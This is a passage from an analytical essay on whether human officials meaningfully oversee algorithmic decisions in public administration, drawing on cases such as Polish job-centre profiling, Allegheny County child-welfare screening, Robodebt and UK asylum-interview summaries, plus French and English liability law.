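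They may also do worse, because errors are much rarer in a good system than in most experiments, and it is hard to stay suspicious of a system that is almost always right. The doctors in Qazi's experiment saw wrong advice in half their cases. If a model errs in 2 per cent of files and an official handles 120 a day, she will see two or three errors a day among more than a hundred correct recommendations.

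An authority can still firmly conclude that it should not assume officials will catch a system's errors just because they are qualified and allowed to disagree. Green (2022) goes further. After examining 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he says that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight these policies expect of them. The experiments mostly support him on reliability, though people do correct some errors and sometimes improve considerably on a system. An authority that relies on its officials to do this needs evidence from its own files and staff.

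Even that evidence would be incomplete for decisions like the building permit, which have no agreed right answer. But researchers could show planning officials the same drawings of the timber house with opposite recommendations. If most officials refused the flat roof when the system recommended refusal and allowed it when the system recommended approval, the applicant would have good reason to doubt that the officials were using their own judgement.

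## What happened in offices that kept a human decision-maker?

A few public offices have left records of how often staff departed from a system's output. These offices are not a representative sample, because researchers, journalists and courts tend to examine a system only after people have complained about it. But their experiences vary widely enough to help explain when a human decision-maker makes a difference.

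### Poland: staff who doubted the system but rarely overruled it

Polish job centres used a program from 2014 to 2019 to measure people's employability and allocate help, which Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska examine in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020). The government promoted the program as a transparent and uniform way to identify people's obstacles to work, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*.

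A clerk asked the jobseeker questions and chose from fixed answers. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The program turned the answers into a score and assigned each person to one of three profiles, which determined the services they could apply for. Profile I covered 2 per cent of the unemployed, profile II 65 per cent and profile III 33 per cent. People in profile III could get very little help. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be put in that profile.

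Clerks could change a profile but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, according to figures published by Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group. Critics blamed a lack of time, fear of supervisors and faith in the program's objectivity.

Trust in the system can explain only part of the very high approval rate, because distrust was also widespread. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Even if the centres that called it useless had handled 44 per cent of the files and made all the changes to profiles, their clerks would have changed only about 1.3 per cent of the profiles they handled.

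The official override rate may also miss some resistance. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have picked different answers from the list, and this would not have appeared in the statistics as an override.

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal, arguing mainly that Parliament should have specified in a statute which data the program could use. The Tribunal agreed in 2018, and the government abolished profiling the following year. The clerks' passivity played little part in the legal argument.

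### Austria: a dispute about what counsellors would do

Austria's employment service, AMS, planned a similar system but ran into legal trouble before it could introduce the system nationwide. The model estimated a jobseeker's chances of finding work from data such as age, sex, education and past employment, then sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects. AMS wanted to concentrate its more expensive help on the middle group. In a published version of the formula, being a woman lowered the estimate, and caring for children lowered it further for women but not for men.

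Counsellors could move people to another group, so AMS regarded the model as decision support. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned its use from the start of 2021, partly because it expected busy counsellors to adopt the results routinely. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, reasoning that counsellors would have the final say.

In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set aside the lower court's ruling and sent the case back. It applied the test from SCHUFA, which is how far the estimate determines what counsellors do. AMS kept the model out of regular use during the litigation.

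The Austrian case therefore doesn't show how often counsellors would override the algorithm in normal operation. The authority and the first court disagreed about how counsellors would behave, and neither could observe them at work. Poland's experience makes the authority's fear plausible, but a trial that recorded every time a counsellor changed someone's group would have been much better evidence.

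### Allegheny County: staff with information of their own

The best evidence for human judgement comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, staff on its child-welfare hotline have used a screening tool to help decide which reports to investigate. The call screener hears what the caller alleges, for example that a neighbour's child is often alone at night. The tool draws on county records, such as earlier reports and time in jail, and displays a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be removed from home. If the score is above a certain level, the county investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception.

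For a time, a fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs and display scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The screeners did considerably better than most of the laboratory results would suggest, most likely because they had heard the caller and could look at the family's records themselves, so a strange score clashed with something they already knew. The study compared the displayed scores with corrected scores, so it shows that staff resisted some faulty calculations, but not that their decisions were right for the children.

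Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that if the county had simply followed the tool, the share of Black children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. In the decisions staff actually made, the gap was 9 points. Staff said they considered the family's whole situation and allowed for the tool's limitations. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that staff disagreed with the tool about a third of the time, compared with one case in 170 in Poland.

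County officials called the comparison hypothetical, because they had never intended the tool to decide alone. That is true, but only a hypothetical comparison can isolate what the staff contributed. A more serious problem is that a smaller racial gap does not prove that more children were safe. Staff could have narrowed the gap by overlooking some Black children in danger or by investigating some white families without good reason. The county can seldom check, because it may never learn what happened to a child whose case it did not investigate.

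Anna Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed the staff, and found that they received little information about how the tool produced its scores. Some staff also felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often. The county has since replaced the original model with newer versions, so these findings describe the tool's early years.

### The Dutch childcare benefits: a review without reasons

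The Dutch tax authority also had people check the files its model selected, but gave them much less information. From 2013, a self-learning model scored childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The officials were not told why an application had scored highly.

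Suppose a reviewer opened the file of a mother with children in daycare. If he had known that her nationality had raised her score, he could have discounted it. Without knowing why the model had selected her, he could only search the file for errors, and a year of childcare paperwork nearly always contains one, such as a missing signature. He might then have taken a trivial error as confirmation that the model had been right to select her.

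A trivial fault could ruin parents, because they could have to repay the whole year's allowance. Much of the harm came from this rule and from fraud investigations that treated whole groups of parents as suspects. Giving reviewers better information would have helped some families, but the repayment rule would have been just as harsh.

The authority has since stopped using the model, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations* (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026), a report by three French government inspectorates, links the resignation to SyRI. But SyRI was a separate system that combined government data to detect fraud, and a court in The Hague had already stopped it in February 2020.

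### Robodebt: what happened when staff stopped checking

Australia went further and removed the official's check. Its benefits agency had been investigating about 20,000 possible overpayments a year, and staff often asked employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, a program compared people's annual income from tax records with the income they had reported every fortnight. Cases rose to as many as 20,000 a week.

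If the two sources differed, the agency asked the person to explain. If she didn't provide evidence, the program spread her annual income evenly over the year. For example, a student might have earned A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income while on benefits. Her A$13,000 spread over 26 fortnights comes to A$500 each. The program would have counted A$500 as unreported income in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$6,500 altogether, and calculated a debt from that.

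Her payslips would have shown the mistake immediately. An official would often have obtained them under the old procedure, but under the new one she had to find them herself, sometimes years later and from an employer that no longer existed.

The scheme used averaged income to raise debts against more than 400,000 people. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid, and it later refunded the others. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

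In Robodebt, losing the evidence that officials used to collect probably did more harm than losing their judgement. An official who saw only the averaged figures would have approved the same false debts, and a fully automated program with accurate pay records for each fortnight would have avoided most of them. The case therefore doesn't prove, as is often claimed, that a person should take every decision.

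### When a machine also describes the case

In Allegheny County, the screener could compare a score with the caller's account. Tools that summarise files can weaken this advantage, because an official may know the case mainly through the summary. She may become suspicious of a score that clashes with the file, but a summary that omits an asylum seeker's arrest reads as smoothly as one that includes it, so she would have to check the original record to find the omission.

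The British government has tested an AI tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than those without one. This was a saving of 32 per cent, which implies a review time of about 49 minutes instead of 72. The evaluation covered 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. In a sample of decisions checked for quality, a similar share met the standard in both groups.

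Before officials saw any summaries, however, technical specialists read them all and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore compared decisions made without a summary to those made using one that a specialist had checked. It could not show whether officials would notice a faulty summary themselves.

The other results are also weak evidence. Only 26 of the officials who had used the tool answered the survey, and about six of them (23 per cent) were not fully confident in its summaries. Byline Times (2025) cites a report by the news service Context that half of the officials who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. None of the officials interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is only partly reassuring, because people in the experiments often failed to notice that advice had swayed them.

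The designers had also left out references to the transcript, to keep the pilot technically simple. An official who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source, and some said this meant they saved hardly any time. A second tool, which searches for information about the countries people have fled, did better. Users reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82 per cent of queries, though they still had to open the full policy document. It saved an average of 37 minutes per case.

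It is unclear how the summaries saved time. In *Asylum*, a parliamentary answer of April 2026, the minister said that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim (Norris, 2026). If they read it as carefully as before, the summary could still have saved time by helping them navigate the transcript or remember a case they had put aside. But they may also have skimmed pages they thought the summary had covered, and the total time per case doesn't show whether they did.

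### From the pilot to every asylum case

On 20 April 2026, Norris was still citing figures from the 2024 pilot when asked about the summary tool's accuracy. The tool went into regular use a week later, and officials then had to catch the faults that specialists had previously filtered out.

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but it bases its findings on ministers' letters and official replies to information requests. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22 per cent) failed.

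If the Home Office chose those 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between about 17 and 28 per cent, roughly two or three times the rate in the pilot. But the Home Office has not published the sampling results or the marking form its experts used. A failure could mean a wrong date or a missing account of torture, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 45 failures would have mattered.

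At a failure rate of 22 per cent, officials would receive 220 faulty summaries in every 1,000 cases. If they caught half, they would still decide 110 people's claims with a faulty summary in mind. Those decisions would not necessarily be wrong, because the fault may be irrelevant or the official may have read the passage in the transcript. Without a record of what officials corrected, nobody can estimate the number of wrong decisions.

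The asylum seeker is the person most likely to notice a mistake in the summary, but Illingworth points out that she cannot see it, although she may correct the record of her interview. According to Open Rights Group, the Home Office does not tell her that it has used the tool.

The Home Office maintains that its AI tools only help trained staff find their way through interviews and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The article also reports that the independent borders inspector may examine the tools next year. The inspector had previously described the effectiveness and reliability of one of them as "varied".

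An appeal may not provide an entirely fresh look at the case either. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges are allowed to use Microsoft's Copilot to summarise evidence, list the disputed issues and fill in decision templates. They cannot use it for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their judgments. But selecting the issues is part of judging, because a judge is less likely to ask about something missing from the list.

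### A mistake caught by reading

A case from British social work shows how weak the protection of a human decision-maker can be. For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people involved with public-sector AI between June and August 2025. One participant described a social worker who had used Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that it "called out something completely different". The participant said that if the social worker had not read it, the person in her care might not have received the right care plan.

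The story is second-hand, and a single near miss doesn't show how common such mistakes are. Councils may not know either. Lyu and colleagues report that councils rarely mention error rates or rework when they discuss AI, and that they pay little attention to near misses. A council that measures the time its tool saves, but not the mistakes people catch, will tend to conclude that the tool works well.

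Some AI use also happens without any formal supervision. The same participant said the council had well over a thousand ChatGPT users a month. Others said that staff had entered sensitive case notes into public AI tools and that formal training was lacking.

Automatic transcription carries less risk of this kind when officials attend the conversation themselves. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* reports that every probation officer in England and Wales now has a transcription tool called Justice Transcribe. The government says trials saved 25,000 hours over more than 150,000 meetings, or about ten minutes per meeting. One officer said she finally had time to look at the person in front of her. She can also check the transcript against her memory, at least for a few days, but a colleague who inherits the file a year later has only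 the text.

### The tools in French ministries

France is adopting similar tools quickly. Cunéo and colleagues cite a government list of 141 AI products, more than half of them launched by administrations in 2024 or 2025. At the Ministry of the Interior, a tool called Parole transcribes interviews with child victims so that officers can concentrate on the child. At France Travail, 51,000 of 55,000 staff had adopted the chatbot ChatFT by the end of 2025 for tasks such as writing reports and summaries.

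France Travail's NEO comes closer to shaping a decision. Advisers can ask it questions about a jobseeker's file in ordinary language, and it picks out points to discuss at the interview. The agency can also share the resulting summary with its partners. This saves the jobseeker from repeating her story, but if NEO leaves out a health problem, several advisers may start from the same incomplete summary. The interview provides some protection because she can mention the problem herself.

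The most detailed results come from a tool that drafts replies to people's comments on public services. Officials can change a draft and remain responsible for it, and each reply includes a statement that AI helped to write it. The average response time fell from 19 days to three. With the tool, 68 per cent of users found the reply useful, compared with 57 per cent without it.

These figures are more informative than most because they include the opinions of the people who received the replies. Still, a useful reply is not necessarily accurate, and a reply to a comment rarely settles anyone's rights. French users are told that AI helped write a courteous letter, yet British asylum seekers are reportedly not told that it helped prepare their case.

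Most of the other evidence is about time saved, and much of it is reported by users. At the national health insurance fund, for example, 35 per cent of users of its internal assistant estimated that it saved them between 15 and 30 minutes a week. The inspectors acknowledge that administrations rarely measure such gains directly. These estimates also don't show how often officials corrected a draft or approved a mistake.

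Trials are now reaching files where a mistake would matter more. In January 2026, the national fund for disability support and its partners chose 11 local disability offices to test AI. Some will test a chatbot that answers staff's legal questions. Others will test software that splits and files application documents and checks whether an application is admissible. If such software misfiled the physiotherapist's letter in the case of the man with the back condition, an official could carefully assess everything she was shown and never see the letter. Some user associations have expressed reservations about using AI to assess people's needs.

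Urssaf, which collects social security contributions, is planning an assistant that would analyse the facts and relevant case law to help about 150 staff prepare appeals. Article 47 prevents a program from deciding an administrative appeal alone, but not from drafting the analysis that the reviewers read first.

### What separated the better cases from the worse?

Independent information seems to have mattered most. The Allegheny screeners had the caller's account, while the Dutch reviewers were not told why a case had been selected and had an incentive to look for faults. Polish clerks met the jobseeker in person, but what they learned was of limited use because they had to reduce it to fixed answers before the program used it.

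It is harder to judge from the rules how free staff were to disagree. Polish clerks could change a profile but almost never did, whereas Allegheny's staff departed from high scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval. Managers' attitudes may matter more than formal power, which would fit the Polish clerks' reported fear of their supervisors. Allegheny's approval requirement may also have helped, because it gave screeners a colleague to discuss doubtful cases with.

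Independent information, such as a transcript, lets an asylum official correct a summary only if she has time to read it. An authority that introduces a tool to save time may then assign each official more cases, which would take away the time she needs to check the tool's output. The British pilot ran for two eight-week periods, too short to show whether managers would eventually do this.

These influences are difficult to separate because the offices also differed in their laws, staff and technology. A hotline team that specialises in child protection may be better at judging its cases than a clerk who handles unemployed people's cases. Nobody has given comparable teams the same tool and varied only their information, time or freedom to disagree.

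Even in the better cases, officials got little feedback on outcomes. An Allegheny screener who decides against an investigation may hear about the child again only if someone makes another report. A Polish clerk who left a woman in profile III could not see whether training would have got her a job, because the profile largely kept her out of training. Officials who use the Home Office's summaries could at least learn from its expert checks which details the summaries tend to get wrong, if the results reach them.

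## Who answers when an algorithm advised a wrong decision?

Suppose the benefits office refuses the woman who applied for the income-tested benefit. She earns €1,140 a month, below the ceiling of €1,200. Her sister lends her another €100 a month, which she entered on the form as "other money received", with a note that it was a loan. The rules do not count loans as income, but the program adds the €100, puts her income at €1,240 and recommends a refusal. An official who has three minutes for the file confirms the refusal.

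Several people contributed to this mistake. A programmer treated every payment as income, the supplier never tested the program on loans, a director bought it, a manager set the three-minute limit, and the official missed the note. But under French law the woman can bring her whole claim against the authority without working out who was most to blame.

### What she has to prove

She can first ask the office to reconsider. The Conseil d'État's 2022 study suggests making this step compulsory before anyone takes an automated decision to court, so that offices correct technical errors themselves and judges hear only real disagreements.

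If the office stands by the refusal, she can ask an administrative court to overturn it. The Conseil d'État expects courts to decide most of these cases as they do now, by checking whether the decision complied with the law and not how the system worked. She therefore has to show that she earned €1,140 and that the other €100 was a loan. Her payslips, her bank statements and a letter from her sister may be enough, and she does not need the program's code.

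She may also want compensation. If the benefit is worth €150 a month and the dispute lasts ten months, the office owes her €1,500 in arrears. She may have paid €120 in overdraft charges because the money did not come. An unlawful decision by a French authority always counts as a fault, whether or not a program helped to make it, but she still has to prove her loss and that the fault directly caused it. If she had really earned €1,240, the office would have had to refuse her anyway, so the letter's failure to mention the algorithm would not entitle her to compensation.

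The Conseil d'État thinks it would be wrong to make users of a public service bear the risk of errors that come with statistical tools. Making the authority pay for those errors also gives it a reason to choose reliable tools. The authority's liability seems even clearer when the system only gives advice, because nobody would excuse an office whose staff had relied on an outdated legal manual. Likewise, if the office's chatbot had wrongly told the woman that loans count as income and she had therefore not applied, the authority would be as much at fault as if a clerk had told her so.

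### Does it matter that an official confirmed it?

For this benefit, the official's involvement changes surprisingly little.

| | The program decided alone | An official decided with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that the result was wrong | She proves her true income | The same |
| Other grounds for overturning it | The office broke a condition for full automation, for example by leaving out the notice | The official's part was empty, so the conditions for full automation applied after all |
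| What she can ask the office to explain | How the program processed her case, in detail | How much the program contributed, and which data and weights it used |
| Compensation for an unlawful refusal | She proves her loss and the direct link | The same, since the authority answers for both the official and the program |

The official's role matters more if the woman blames the authority for neglecting the system rather than for the refusal itself. The Conseil d'État expects courts may develop a duty of vigilance for authorities that use AI, guided by human primacy. The duty would be stricter for systems that make frequent or serious errors. The study compares it to the upkeep of public works, where the authority has to show it did what was necessary to prevent the harm. But the woman would still have to show a direct link between the neglect and her loss, which is harder if an official made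 a judgement in between. The authority could then cite the official's mistake to argue that its own failure to test the program did not directly cause the loss.

Discretion makes a bigger difference. If the office refuses the woman help from its hardship fund, she cannot show that it got a number wrong, so she has to challenge how the official reached the decision. Sales suggests that an English court should then ask whether the official considered how relevant the system's inputs were to the decision, how accurate the system is in practice, how much the factors it leaves out matter, and how uncertain the link is between the inputs and the prediction. Few officials with three minutes per file could show that they had considered all this.

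Someone may also suffer serious harm even though the authority is not at fault. Suppose a carefully tested medical model still fails people with one rare disease, and nobody yet knows how to correct it. The Conseil d'État thinks a court could let the authority keep using the model but order it to compensate those patients, on the principle that a few people should not bear an exceptional burden for everyone else's benefit. Compensation would be due only if the harm was both serious and confined to a small group.

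### Stopping the program

If the woman wins, the office has to correct her case, but the program may make the same mistake with someone else. To prevent this, somebody has to challenge the system itself, as the organisations suing over the family-benefits score are trying to do.

People can challenge the regulation that created the system, if there is one. Otherwise they may be able to challenge a document that sets out how the system works, provided the document has significant effects on people's rights or situation. The Conseil d'État thinks high-risk systems would probably meet this condition. In an emergency, a judge can also order an authority to stop or change a system that seriously and obviously violates a fundamental freedom, but the harm must already have happened or be imminent. In 2020 a judge found no urgency in a challenge to a decree on DataJust, a planned algorithm for personal-injury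 compensation, because the decree allowed the state to develop the algorithm but not to use it.

A court can also object that a system's results cannot be checked. In 2017 a federal court in Texas sided with teachers in Houston over software that scored them on their pupils' progress. The school district could consider the scores when dismissing teachers, and the supplier admitted that errors were possible, but the teachers could not have their scores independently checked. The court did not object to using an algorithm as such.

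French courts would probably leave an authority largely free to choose between a system and a human decision-maker, as long as it obeys the law. Even if a system is unlawful, a court may hesitate to order it switched off immediately, so it could keep refusing people in the meantime. The Conseil d'État points out that an authority may depend on the system to keep a service running, and compares this to cases in which courts have refused to order the demolition of a public building built in the wrong place.

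English courts face the same difficulty with past decisions. If a program has wrongly refused 2,000 people and one of them sues, the court has to decide what happens to the other 1,999. Sales thinks courts may have to devise orders that do justice to the claimant but give the authority time to repair an expensive and generally effective system. He suggests test cases or group litigation, because English administrative courts have no formal procedure for jointly examining claims that involve the same algorithm.

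He also worries about the claimant's position before trial. A claim for judicial review must normally start within three months, which leaves little time to investigate an opaque system. He would like courts to extend the deadline more readily and to expect authorities to disclose the relevant facts before the claim begins. He also suggests that, where there are signs of a systemic fault, the authority should have to explain how the system works and what results it produces in other cases, which seems right because only the authority has the other 1,999 files.

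### Who pays in the end?

After compensating the woman, the authority can try to recover the money from the supplier. The Conseil d'État thinks the two should leave the technical argument about causes until then, to spare her one or more long lawsuits. It advises authorities to put conciliation clauses in their contracts and to agree in advance on a joint expert who will determine what went wrong. But the supplier may have a good defence if it followed the office's own specification to count all money received as income.

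The woman could also sue the supplier directly, but she has little reason to. Under product liability rules, she would have to prove that the program was defective, though not that the supplier was at fault. The supplier could escape liability by showing that the defect arose later, for example when the authority retrained a model. These rules are mainly meant for injuries and damaged property, so they would hardly help someone who has lost a benefit.

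The official will probably pay nothing, because French authorities normally bear the cost of mistakes their staff make at work. Officials pay out of their own pockets only for serious personal misconduct. Criminal liability is even less likely, since missing a note about a loan is nothing like the conduct it requires. Someone who contributes only indirectly to an accidental injury or death commits an offence only by deliberately breaking a specific safety rule, or through a serious fault that exposed others to a grave danger they could not have been unaware of.

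But her manager may still discipline her, and if a newspaper reports the case, it may well be her mistake that people remember.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can similarly absorb the blame when something goes wrong, even if they had little control over the system, which protects the technology's reputation.

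One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early news reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which misled them. Managers had also kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a filter.

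In 2009, an Air France plane crashed into the Atlantic after frozen speed sensors caused the autopilot to hand control back to the pilots and one of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that plane. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

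An authority can design a benefits office in much the same way. If its rules describe the program's output as advice and require an official to check every result, each wrong refusal is by definition a failure to check. The official in the woman's case made a mistake, as the pilots and the plant operators did. But blaming only the official leaves the programmer's rule about loans and the three-minute limit in place, so the next official will probably make the same mistake.

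However, Elish studies how the public and the press assign blame, mostly in the United States, and not who is legally liable. In France, the rule that the authority pays gives officials real protection. Her cases were also sudden, famous accidents, while a faulty benefits program may do harm unnoticed for several years. Her counterexample, the Therac-25, is more similar to such a program. This machine gave patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s, but the accidents became public only after months of investigation, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Governments were also blamed in the Dutch benefits affair and Robodebt, though only after years of harm. A benefits official may therefore be most at risk of blame when a single tragic case makes the news before anyone has noticed a pattern.

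### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Green argues more broadly that policies requiring human oversight help to create this problem. Of the 41 policies he examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that people keep their discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He doubts that people can reliably correct algorithms, so he argues that these policies make flawed systems look safe enough to use and that institutions can then blame their staff when a system causes harm.

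His example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police acted on a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that facial recognition had not failed and called the investigation "horrible". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the police leadership had chosen to use it.

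The Detroit case is good evidence that institutions can shift blame, but it does not show that the officers were powerless. An officer who knows that a system is nearly always wrong can at least check an alibi before making an arrest. It seems fairest to hold the officers responsible for the investigation and the leadership responsible for giving them such a poor tool.

Green would require an authority to justify a high-stakes system before using it, rather than let algorithms decide alone. The authority would first have to show that the use is acceptable at all. Green wants to ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the technology becomes. For the rest, the authority would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If little discretion is needed and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can largely make the decision.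 If a lot is needed and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people would also decide alone unless rigorous tests showed that the algorithm helped them.

If the authority wants people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to prove beforehand that they can. Researchers would first test the arrangement on ordinary people in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then on the professionals who will use it. After launch, the authority would keep monitoring how staff use the system, for example whether they override it more often for one racial group than another. In the woman's case, the office would have had to find out in advance whether officials with three minutes per file spot a note about a loan. If the officials did not, the office could not have presented their approval as a safeguard.

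The authority would then have to publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already have to do something similar for surveillance technology. They submit a report, and the city council discusses it at a public meeting and approves or rejects the plan. Green suggests that American state and federal agencies use their procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how they responded.

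This would fill a gap in the French system, where courts are unlikely to question a legal choice to use an algorithm. It would also draw attention to the director who bought the program. But such tests take time and money, and until they are finished, applicants have to live with the mistakes that officials make without an algorithm. Public approval also gives little protection to people with few allies. A council could well vote for a fraud detection system harsh on benefit claimants, because most voters will never claim the benefit.

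### Someone to question

The best reply to Green is that an official can be useful even if she is bad at catching errors. The woman can ask the official whether she read the note and why she did not believe it, and a court can then examine the official's answer.

English law gives this reply some support. Sales explains that if Parliament has entrusted a decision to a particular person, that person may not pass it to someone else and so escape responsibility. A legal power to delegate to another official cannot be assumed to cover delegation to a machine. An official who approves an algorithm's output without thinking may therefore be acting unlawfully, and the applicant can win on that ground. Sales also wants courts to be especially careful with reasons an authority supplies later if the official accountable for the system cannot explain why it reached its result.

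The official in the woman's case can say whether she saw the note, but probably not why the program counts loans as income or who decided that three minutes was enough. Green could fairly say that the woman is still questioning the wrong person. An authority that takes accountability seriously would also name the director who chose the system and make him answer for it in public. The need for someone to question is a good reason to keep an official in the decision, but it does not justify using an untested program.

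### What if one official is solely responsible?

Some lawmakers want to make the person who decides solely responsible, as Italy does for public decisions that use AI. They hope she will think for herself if she cannot blame the computer, but she may instead conclude that following its advice is safer.

A simple model shows what this depends on. Let *p* be how likely the official thinks it is that a recommendation is wrong. Let *F* be the blame she expects if she wrongly follows it, and *O* the blame if she wrongly overrides it. If she cared only about avoiding blame, she would override the recommendation when:

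- *p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *O*, or equivalently *p* > *O* / (*F* + *O*)

Suppose an official wants to minimise the blame she can expect. If following a wrong recommendation and overriding a right one bring the same blame, she overrides the system whenever she thinks it is more likely to be wrong than right. If overriding a right recommendation brings three times as much blame, she overrides the system only when she is more than 75 per cent sure that it is wrong.

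Sole responsibility encourages independent judgement if officials are blamed more for wrongly following the program. It does little if managers still forgive officials who followed the program and demand an explanation from those who did not. Someone also has to discover the mistake. An applicant who is wrongly refused may never appeal, while an auditor may find a payment that the official wrongly approved against the program's advice. In that office, following a recommended refusal remains the safer choice, whatever the statute says about responsibility. Sole responsibility also does not give the official more than three minutes to decide.

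The evidence is indirect. Accountability reduced errors in the 2000 flight simulator experiment, but students who have to explain themselves to a researcher are in a very different position from officials who could lose their jobs. Green also cites research showing that automation can weaken people's sense of control and responsibility, so officials may not feel that a decision is theirs even if they are legally responsible for it.

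In aviation, an American regulation has for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. Yet research cited by Elish finds that pilots generally become less aware of what is happening as automation increases, and that their skills decline with disuse. This happens even though their own lives are at risk, which gives them a stronger reason to pay attention than any law could. The research suggests that legal responsibility alone will not keep an official alert through 120 files a day. It is not an argument against autopilots, since flying has become much safer with automation, as Elish acknowledges.

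A personally accountable decision-maker can also depart from a system's advice for the wrong reasons. Green reports that American judges in several places have often detained defendants before trial when the system recommended release. Fear of blame may partly explain this, because a judge may face public anger if a released defendant commits a crime, while hardly anyone notices when a defendant is jailed unnecessarily. A benefits official who is solely responsible for a decision may likewise learn to prefer the mistake she is less likely to be blamed for, which in an office worried about fraud will often be wrongly refusing a claim.

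## How can an authority make the official's decision real?

Making an official responsible for a decision does not give her the time, information or freedom to make it. An authority has to plan for these before it introduces a system, and then check that she still has them in her everyday work.

Suppose a fund run by a French *département* does the ordinary work of helping people pay a rental deposit or clear rent arrears. MHCLG Digital's *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026), a blog post from the British housing ministry, describes officers who gather evidence, assess eligibility and write personal housing plans, often with large caseloads and several computer systems. They spend much of their time on repetitive administration, which a program could reduce.

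The fund receives 12,000 applications a year, and three officials decide them. Applicants must live in the département, earn less than a set ceiling and not have received help in the past year. If they meet these fixed conditions, an official has discretion to judge whether a payment would secure their home. The director is considering a program that would check the conditions and use a model, trained on old files, to suggest a grant or a refusal.

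### Who decides what?

The fund could use the program to support every decision. An official would then read each applicant's file and could respond to anything unusual in it. But the officials would spend as long on obvious grants as on doubtful refusals, and approving one obvious grant after another may make them less alert.

An authority could also let the program grant aid in clear cases and leave every refusal to an official. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes this for humanitarian aid, where a system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak has not yet trained the model on real data, so the paper does not show that the design works. The idea is still attractive, because a family may lose its home after a wrong refusal, which is worse than the fund losing some money on a wrong grant. If the program granted 6,000 applications, the officials would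 also have twice as long for each of the others.

However, a program that never refuses anyone can still affect who gets refused. Suppose half the applicants have regular payslips and half have irregular earnings, and equal numbers in each group should get help. The program recognises a clear case more easily when the applicant has payslips. The officials treat both groups alike and wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the people who should get help.

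| | Regular payslips | Irregular earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Applicants who should get help | 5,400 | 5,400 |
| Automatic grants, all correct | 4,200 | 1,800 |
| Others who should get help and whose files go to an official | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| Wrong refusals | 60 | 180 |

People with irregular earnings receive three times as many wrong refusals, although the program has refused nobody and the officials have no prejudice against them. They also wait longer. If the fund's budget runs out in October, the program will have paid its clear cases in minutes, while many other applicants will still be waiting for an official. The officials may also start to suspect a file simply because the program did not grant it.

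The fund can reduce these effects by setting aside part of its budget for the files that officials decide. It can also send the officials 600 of the program's clear cases, chosen at random and not marked as clear. They would then have about 41 minutes per file instead of 45, and they would also be checking the program's grants.

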